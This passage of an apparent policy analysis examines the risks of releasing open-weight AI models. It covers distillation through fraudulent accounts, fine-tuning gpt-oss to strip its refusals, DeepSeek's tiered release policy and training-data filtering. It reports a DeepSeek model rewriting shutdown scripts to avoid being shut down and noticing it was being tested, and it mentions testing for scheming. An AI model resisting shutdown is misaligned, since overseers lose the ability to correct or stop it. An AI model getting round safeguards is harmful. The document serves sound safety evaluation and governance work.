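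The savings are much larger for a narrow skill. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes a system that extracts structured information from radiology reports. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled 2,000 reports for about $5, and fine-tuning an open-weight model on those labels cost $1.17. *D-Skill* (2026) compares a stronger model's attempts at a task with a weaker model's and writes the lessons into a document for the weaker model to read, with no training involved. One such document, made from 99 spreadsheet tasks for $3.28, closed 83% of the gap between two OpenAI models.

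This matters for misuse because an attacker may need only one ability rather than a general-purpose model. But the operator of a hosted model can refuse questions about that ability, which makes a dangerous narrow skill harder to distil than a harmless one such as radiology. Someone who has the weights can avoid these refusals by removing the safeguards. They can also record the probability of every possible next token, which contains more information than the text alone. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) used these probabilities from an open model with 8 billion weights to train three smaller models. Generating the probabilities and training all three models took about 12% of the computation used to train the original.

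Several companies say that competitors have distilled their hosted models on a large scale. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have to be strict to prevent it. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

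These accusations come from competitors, but if they are true, some of the capability that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld may now be in weights that anyone can download from Moonshot. The outputs of a hosted model therefore belong in S, even if its developer has released no components.

### Tacit knowledge and falling costs

People with identical components can still need different amounts of time and resources to use them, because some know things that nobody has written down. Seger and colleagues say this tacit knowledge is often very helpful, and sometimes necessary, for training advanced models. Ai2's account of its own work supports this. Theory cannot predict the right settings for post-training, so the team had to run experiments for each new base model, and it lost at least one of the roughly five days of its first reinforcement-learning run to instability. A less experienced team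 with the same files would probably have lost more time.

Some of this knowledge can be documented. *ReproBridge* (2026) had AI agents reproduce machine-learning papers from the original materials and from versions reorganised for reproduction. The reorganised materials lowered the cost of using the agents by 17–24%, depending on the model. With Anthropic's Opus 5, it fell from $3,480 to $2,865. These figures exclude the cost of preparing the materials and running the experiments, and they may be a poor guide to how much documentation helps with keeping a thousand processors working for two months.

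AI agents can also find improvements by trial and error. The research organisation METR (2026) lists cases in which agents sped up nanochat's training and the low-level code that runs on graphics processors. Tacit knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier than it was in 2023, although it is hard to say how much weaker for the largest models.

The cost of matching a model also falls when nobody releases anything about it. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), calculated that matching GPT-2 cost $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. OpenAI used 5,376 chip-hours and Karpathy used 24. The price of a chip-hour fell only from $8 to $3, so most of the saving came from faster chips and better training methods.

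If the cost of reproducing Olmo 3.1 Think from its data and code fell at the same rate as GPT-2's, it would drop from $2.98 million to about $190,000 in three years. The cost may fall more slowly for a larger model, since enthusiasts have put unusual effort into GPT-2. Still, a developer that publishes everything except the weights is mostly just delaying others from reproducing the model.

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group warned in 2024 that new methods could make regulatory thresholds based on training computation less effective. The US threshold at the time was 10²⁶ operations, which is 25 times Epoch's estimate of the computation used to train R1.

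### Harmless parts of a hazardous whole

Separate developers can also lower a cost together without planning to. ClimbMix made nanochat cheaper, although Nvidia did not publish it for that purpose. *Darwin Family* (2026) merges the weights of other people's released models to improve reasoning, with no additional training. The project also uses open-weight models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One of the merged models ranked sixth on a public GPQA leaderboard in April 2026.

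These examples are benign, but a dangerous capability could be built from separate releases in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that developing one costs $10 million. A dataset from one developer would lower the cost to $9 million, and so would a model from another, but the two together would lower it to $500,000. Each developer, assessing only its own release, would find a saving of $1 million. A criminal group with $1 million could afford the capability only after both the dataset and the model were released.

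Marginal-risk testing compares a release with what is already available. The second developer could use it to detect the risk if they knew about the first release and thought to test the combination, but it would not help if the two developers published at the same time. It could also miss a long series of small steps. Ten releases that each cut the cost by a quarter, slightly less than the reduction ClimbMix made for nanochat, would together take $10 million down to about $560,000. Each release might stay within a limit on its individual effect, so a standard would also need a limit on the total cost c(k, S).

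Government secrecy rules address a similar problem through classification by compilation, under which a collection can be secret even if none of its items is. This works best when one authority controls the items. No one controls published AI components in this way, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly as more are released. Twenty components make 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets, so a standards body could test only the most likely combinations.

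The first developer to release a component is in the hardest position, because its test can be correct on the day of release but wrong a year later if someone else publishes the missing complement. By then the developer can't withdraw its own component. Its best chance to account for such complements is before release, when it can only guess what others will publish.

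## Testing a release against what is already available

A developer can find out which components people can download today, but not which ones others will publish next year. Several developers now base release decisions largely on comparing a planned release with what is already available. They are trying to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other available tools create.

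### Estimating marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step method for this comparison, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The analyst first names a particular threat and the people who might carry it out, since a lone hacker and a government have different resources. The next two steps are to establish how much harm the threat already causes without open-weight models and how well existing defences work. The fourth is to look for evidence that open-weight models increase that harm. The last two are to judge how easily defences could adapt and to state the assumptions behind the estimate.

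They worked through two threats and reached opposite conclusions:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist |
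| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low, with no known successful misuse of open models | Considerable, because fine-tuned models make it easy for non-experts |
| Ease of new defences | Fairly good, since AI also helps defenders find flaws | Poor, since the models run on a phone |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better tools and use them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

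Nobody can recall the weights of a flaw-finding model or an image generator once they are released. The conclusions about the two differ because defenders can also use the flaw-finding model, while a person shown in a fake image gains nothing from having the generator.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They thought these six failed to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. The paper's 25 authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and GitHub, which all have an interest in openness, but the demand for a baseline is still reasonable. However, a lack of recorded harm is weak evidence about the next, more capable model, because nobody can have misused a model that doesn't exist yet, so developers have to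 test what a model can do before they release it.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. A model might add little risk compared with other open-weight models, but a lot compared with offering the same model only as a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues allow for both comparisons, and warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* supports that warning, reporting that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

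The full edition that followed, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model has open weights. If so, a given capability adds more risk when the model can be downloaded than when it is offered as a service, even though the service's filters are unreliable. The report also calls for stronger critical infrastructure and better tools for detecting AI-generated content. These would lower a release's marginal risk without any change to the model, which is why Kapoor and colleagues devoted two of their six steps to defences.

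An estimate of marginal risk can also go out of date. The cybersecurity column above was a fair summary in early 2024, but GLM 5.3's Firefox attacks have since made it outdated. Even a perfect estimate would not be enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot weigh added risk against added benefit and leaves out risks nobody has thought of.

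### DeepSeek's tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its 12-page "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary", which makes this kind of comparison a release rule. DeepSeek also reaffirmed there that it intends to keep publishing weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy as China's first frontier-risk policy tailored to open-weight models.

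The policy covers four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as large-scale persuasion and deception), and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that it includes self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

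In each domain, DeepSeek's evaluators must determine, in order, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a particular release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The last finding can differ between a hosted service and a download because the service's filters stay on DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek therefore assesses the two channels separately, and approval for one does not carry over to the other. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that every model DeepSeek plans to publish must undergo guardrail-free evaluation, which tests it in all four domains without those filters, as a person who downloads it would run it.

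DeepSeek then compares the model with two sets of reference models. One consists of the strongest models that anyone can download, and the other of the leading models that companies offer only through interfaces they control. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers in each domain. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the conditions for each:

| Tier | Capability in the domain | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
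|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the frontier reference set | Analyse the risk against red lines, apply strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), test without guardrails, consider a staged release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference set | Show through a red-line analysis that there is a documented safety margin, and get the committee's approval |

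A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, whatever other models can do. At L3, DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless the analysis finds that the risk remaining after safeguards is far enough below the red line, and it records this margin internally. The red-line categories refer to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, published jointly by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

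For each harm it identifies, DeepSeek has to record the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the release does not go ahead. The company can then pause it, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

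The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. Members come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. The people who evaluate a model must be organisationally separate from those who manage its release. These are useful precautions, but all the permanent members work for the company whose releases they approve. 刘 questions whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

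ChinaTechNews also notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. Outsiders can test published weights and dispute the claim that a model was L1, but they cannot check a margin recorded only in an internal file, even though the decision to publish an L3 model would depend on it.

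### One model in two tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is unusually good at hacking but otherwise unremarkable. The scores here are invented, and a higher score means more dangerous capability.

| Domain | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Strongest hosted model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 65 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 40 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
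| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 41 | 44 | 63 | L1 |
| Average | 52 | 56 | 72 | (not used) |

If the tier were based on an average across domains, the new model would be L1 and DeepSeek could publish it after the ordinary assessment. Assigning a separate tier for each domain prevents this. The weights are a single set of numbers, so nobody can publish the model's knowledge of chemistry without also publishing its hacking skills, and the cyberattack tier therefore applies to the whole model.

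DeepSeek could still offer the model as a hosted service if the service's filters worked well enough. It could try to show that the model is a safe distance from the red line, or reduce the model's hacking ability, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could also wait. If in nine months the strongest open-weight model scores 85 on cyberattacks and the strongest hosted model scores 95, the same file will be L1 in every domain, and its tier will no longer require a red-line analysis, even though the model will be no safer than before.

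The tiers are also sensitive to measurement error. The new model qualifies as L3 by only two points, and many tests of dangerous capabilities have larger margins of error. DeepSeek would need a rule for near ties, and the cautious rule would be to use the higher tier.

### Training a model to be dangerous before releasing it

An evaluation without guardrails still tests the model as the developer trained it, including its refusals, but someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them for harm. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm such fine-tuning could enable.

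Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker by training the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% with no loss of general ability.

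For biology, the researchers then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. The training data included public and internal biology questions, as well as laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 hacking challenges from competitions to practice on.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared its results for gpt-oss with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what a determined attacker might get out of a hosted model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, so o3 also served as a rough absolute limit. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help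 to create known biological threats.

| Area | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | About equal on two, slightly better than R1 on one, clearly better on one |
| Biology, four outside tests by SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than R1 with web search |
| Cybersecurity | Equal or worse on every test | Not tested |

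On simulated networks, where an attack takes a long series of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early, and it had already been trained extensively in the skills needed to avoid them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be feasible when searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably give an attacker away on a live system.

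OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to biological capabilities without significantly advancing what was possible, and this contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights. The comparison was uneven because they fine-tuned their own model but not the rival open-weight models. That probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little. Other shortcomings weaken that conclusion. The training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and real attackers might find better methods over the years in which the weights remain available.

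METR (2025) is an external review of the fine-tuning method, based on an early draft and preliminary results that OpenAI shared. It is a useful check on the method but not an endorsement of the release, because it did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, used OpenAI's approach as one part of a broader assessment of Inkling, which it released with full weights in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three sets of internal tests of Inkling and a smaller version of it. The first measured knowledge of weapons and hacking and the ability to use it. The second covered a wide range of harmful requests, including some where the model could use tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio,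 so it could detect both too many refusals and too few. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI tested general misuse, Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users such as people at risk of suicide, FAR.AI tested weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

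OpenAI's study is stronger on what a well-funded attacker could do, because it describes the attacker, the training and the comparisons in detail. Thinking Machines looked at more kinds of harm and brought in more outside testers. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use, which a comparison of scores can miss. Thinking Machines said this was not a complete release standard. It had yet to decide what evidence would justify wider access and what should stop a release.

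### An outside evaluation of DeepSeek's model

DeepSeek has commissioned outside tests too. About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI also co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, so it is not a complete outsider.

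Its testers found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and the best closed models in every area they examined. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and could make some sensitive laboratory work easier by helping to troubleshoot experiments. Under DeepSeek's new policy, these results would apparently have placed the model at L1 in all four domains.

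In tests for loss of control, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without service filters and in 12% with them. Concordia AI urges caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test, particularly in this kind of experiment. That could bias the result in either direction, since a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or might treat the shutdown script as one more obstacle in a puzzle.

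Even so, the result shows a limit of capability-based tiers. A model can be rated L1 for loss of control because it is bad at copying and improving itself, yet still resist being switched off. DeepSeek's second question, about what a model is inclined to do, should reveal that resistance, but the answer would not change the model's tier.

Attacks on the safeguards, in which testers adapted their prompts as they went, lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding the service filters raised its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the domain. Concordia AI used an API, so it did not test the effects of fine-tuning. Its figures are therefore closer to what an ordinary user would encounter than to the worst case that OpenAI looked for.

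### How far behind the open-weight reference is

DeepSeek's L2 tier covers the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. Hedlin cited a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, a figure from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

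The estimate comes from matching each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. In a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than another model seven months older, which was not among the best at hacking even when it came out. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put V4-Pro about eight months behind on a broad set of benchmarks. A model's tier could therefore depend on which tests the developer uses, so a standard would have to name them.

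AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The networks also had no active defenders. The open-weight models may be somewhat stronger than they appear, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. AISI does not assume that open-weight models will keep pace with the large jumps that some closed models made in April 2026.

Its cost figures are just as relevant to marginal risk. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at list prices, compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro, though a comparison of capability alone would show it adding nothing on those tasks. In the notation of the previous section, a release can leave the highest reachable capability k unchanged and still lower c(k,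 S), the cost of reaching it.

### When each release raises the baseline

The main objection to marginal-risk testing is that each release raises the baseline for the next, so a long series of releases, like the ten cost-cutting ones in the previous section, can pass even if their small increases in risk add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem with their own method and wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk.

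A fixed red line limits the total risk. If the current risk is 40, the red line is at 70 and each release adds 2, there is room for 15 releases. If DeepSeek also required a safety margin of 5, there would be room for 12, and the thirteenth would fail even though it added no more risk than each of the others.

The open-weight models of the past year or so suggest that the drift is real. In August 2025, the fine-tuned gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 could get a good part of the way through AISI's simulated attacks, and by October GLM 5.3 was producing working Firefox attacks. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it covers only 14 months. Developers also use released models to train new ones. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the last stage of Inkling's training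 used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which was also part of the baseline for Inkling.

DeepSeek's policy deals with part of the problem. An L1 model is by definition weaker than something people can already download, so it can't raise the highest available capability in that domain. Any DeepSeek release that does raise it must be L2 or L3, and both levels first require a red-line analysis, which checks the model against a limit that is supposed to stay fixed.

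But DeepSeek doesn't control the other models in its reference sets. If a competitor published a model beyond the red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would become L1. The tier would then allow a release that the red line was meant to prevent, unless DeepSeek blocked it under its general rule against unacceptable risk. The L3 boundary also moves when companies improve their hosted models, even though attackers can use those only through filters and monitoring. If the gap in cybersecurity stays at four to seven months, a capability that is L3 today could be L1 by next summer.

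A defender of marginal-risk testing would argue that once an equivalent model is public, withholding another does little to stop criminals and deprives everyone else of its benefits. This is a good argument when the models are truly equivalent, but it is weaker if the new one is cheaper, easier to fine-tune or better in some languages. It also can't justify the first release to cross a risk threshold, although developers may be tempted to extend it to that case by arguing that somebody else is about to publish a similar model.

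A developer could also record the cumulative contribution of its releases to risk. This would force it to consider the total as well as the latest step, which most marginal-risk tests don't do. But the record only prevents anything if a high total can block a release. A record of DeepSeek's models alone would also miss much of the drift, since Z.ai, Moonshot and others publish strong open-weight models too.

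Some people would give precedent no weight. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. That avoids the moving baseline, but developers would sometimes have to prove the safety of models that add almost nothing to what is already available, and such proof is hard to produce for any general-purpose model.

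Thinking Machines replies more optimistically that the baseline also shifts as defences improve. A model that is too risky to release today may become acceptable once people have fixed vulnerable software and built better detection tools. This is a reason to reconsider old decisions, but the evidence has to show that defences have improved, not just that time has passed. Four to seven months is not long for a hospital or a water company to replace old systems.

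Combining a fixed red line with a marginal test seems better than using either alone. The marginal test keeps developers from spending months on models that add no risk, and the red line limits how far the total risk can grow. But the combination depends on a well-set red line, and "a documented safety margin" means little until someone outside the company can see how it was calculated. The combination would also work much better if several developers adopted the same line, because none could then use a competitor's release as an excuse to cross it.

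### Training data and code

All these tests are about weights. Kapoor and colleagues defined an open model as one whose weights are widely available, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. DeepSeek's policy covers published weights and hosted services. It requires model cards that describe the training data and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it, but its tiers do not determine whether the company may publish a dataset or its training code.

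OpenAI had to decide how much of its own study to release. Wallace and colleagues described their fine-tuning only in general terms and kept the resulting weights private, because a detailed recipe might help the attackers they were trying to imitate. They decided that the benefits of explaining the method outweighed the risk. Seger and colleagues wanted standards for this kind of decision about separate components, but Wallace and colleagues had no tiers or reference models to guide them.

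The same approach could work for data and code. To test a dataset or a set of reinforcement-learning environments, a developer could use it to fine-tune the strongest open-weight model and measure how much more dangerous the model became. The RLVE experiment worked this way, but it measured gains in reasoning. As with other components, a complement that arrives later may make the result out of date. OpenAI's 264 hacking challenges did little for gpt-oss, but they might do much more for a model with better general skills.

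## Training data: filtering it, publishing it or holding it back

If a model scores too high on a test of dangerous capabilities, its developer can filter the hazardous material out of the training data and train again. The new weights may then be safe enough to publish. But anyone who has the filtered material could fine-tune the published weights on it, so publishing the weights makes it more important to keep that material private.

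Suppose Karpathy had deleted every Welsh name from microgpt's list before training. The model would hardly ever produce a name beginning with "Ll", and there would be no refusal training or output filter for a user to remove. But someone could still fine-tune the model on a list of Welsh names, and such lists are easy to find online, so the filter would give very little protection. It would be much stronger if the names were hard to find, or if the model needed a great many of them.

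### How a filter works and where it fails

A large training corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, far more than experts can read. Developers therefore collect examples of what they want to remove and use software to find similar documents. A fast first stage searches every document for keywords and flags those that match. A slower second stage, usually a small language model trained as a classifier, scores only the flagged documents. The developer discards documents that score above a threshold, trains the model on the rest, and tests whether it lacks the targeted knowledge and has kept everything else.

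Because hazardous text is rare, even an accurate filter can remove far more harmless documents than hazardous ones. In an invented example, a corpus of 100 million documents contains 10,000 hazardous ones, and a filter classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It removes 9,900 hazardous documents and misses 100, but it also removes about a million harmless ones, which make up 99% of what it discards. A higher threshold for removal would keep many of these but let more hazardous documents through. Most of the harmless documents lost would be on related subjects, such as vaccine research if the filter targets biological weapons.

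Web text is hard to filter because it comes in many languages and because whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. A filter also covers only the data that the developer runs it on. Much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement-learning tasks, synthetic data and other models' reasoning traces, any of which could reintroduce what the filter removed.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which should discard less harmless text. They concede that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, but consider it safer than relying on safeguards added after pretraining. They add that a developer can train the removed content back into its own model fairly efficiently, while an outsider would find this expensive. A company could therefore publish a filtered model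 and offer a fuller version to approved users.

### Deep Ignorance

The most detailed public test of data filtering on a language model is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtering targeted "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

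They built the keyword list by having a language model extract terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter flagged any document with two or more of these terms, and a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples could then review it. The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak version used the classifier in the final stage, where it cleared almost half of the flagged documents. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, under 1% of the computation used for training, and would cost about $5,800 at Ai2's price.

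A model that always picks the longest of the four answers on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers saw no loss of ability on tests outside biology.

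They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a leading alternative that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Most people who fine-tune open-weight models mean no harm, but they could remove such a safeguard by accident.

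In absolute terms, the protection is modest. The fine-tuning text was about 1/1,800 the size of the models' training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such run at roughly $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand extra steps would be little obstacle to an attacker who can already fine-tune a model. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. That obstacle lasts only until someone publishes a suitable dataset; in the earlier notation, filtering raises c(k, S) only while the removed material stays out of S.

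A filtered model can also use information it never learned in training if the prompt supplies it. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

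O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model adds little. That is fair when one abstract contains the answer, but less reassuring when an agent can search thousands of papers and combine their findings. The operator of a hosted service could also benefit from this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only.

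Filtering does not seem to work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that another group's models, trained on data without toxic text, were not consistently harder to corrupt than ordinary ones. They suspect that filtering suits precise facts found in a small share of documents, and does little about general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, a developer could cite filtering as evidence about biological risk, but hardly about harmful manipulation, DeepSeek's third domain. Teaching the filtered models false biology did not help either, and often raised their scores on the test, perhaps by familiarising them with the subject.

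The experiment was also small by current standards. Even the unfiltered model got only about half the WMDP-Bio questions right, and none of the models was trained to follow instructions. A far larger model that reasons at length might work out some of the missing facts from the remaining data. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, which is interested in filtering for its own open-weight models, described filtering as an active research question "rather than an established solution".

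### Evo 2 and other biological models

Evo 2 is a model of DNA, trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, to predict the next one in a sequence. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this weakened the model on tasks involving human viruses. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins from the training data for its open version, with a similar effect.

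Black and colleagues later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had excluded. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model improved on some of the relevant tasks. This showed that an outsider could restore some of the lost ability, but not how much, because there was no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of several sizes, with and without viral data. Filtering out the viral data made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely intact. The effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the excluded data then restored almost all of the lost ability. Fine-tuning cost more for larger models, but an individual could afford it even at the largest size tested. The researchers concluded that filtering is selective but not durable,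 and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

These tests measured models' ability to predict properties of proteins, not their ability to cause harm. They may also miss knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's answers. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of Evo 2 that examine its internal representations as well as its outputs. Testing internal representations seems a sensible addition to any release standard.

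Filtering can also defeat the purpose of a model. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model for studying viruses, and its developers kept viruses in the training data. They judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their data infect humans. That small share is not very reassuring on its own, since filtering works because a small part of the data can supply much of a particular ability. The model's purpose is a better argument for keeping the viruses, since the model would be useless to its intended users without them.

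Researchers are also trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run then yields two models, one with the dual-use ability and one without. If this works for leading models, a developer could publish some of a model's weights and withhold the rest.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

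Moonshot AI used filtering on a much larger model and for a skill that is harder to isolate. It had noticed that its models got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as it increased the later stages of training. The company traced this to security material in the general data of one stage and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning environments. It removed both when training the version it meant to publish, but kept the general coding tasks.

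The company then gave its models recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, a model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
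| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The further training would have raised the score by 57 points without filtering and still raised it by 48 with the data removed, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the gain. Filtering also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker with several possible targets would barely notice the difference.

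This result is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and the overlap between hacking and ordinary programming probably explains most of the difference. A model that can read code, find errors and use tools already has much of what it needs to exploit a flaw, and Moonshot AI deliberately kept those skills. The removal also came late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", so it presumably retains whatever K3 learned about security in its original training.

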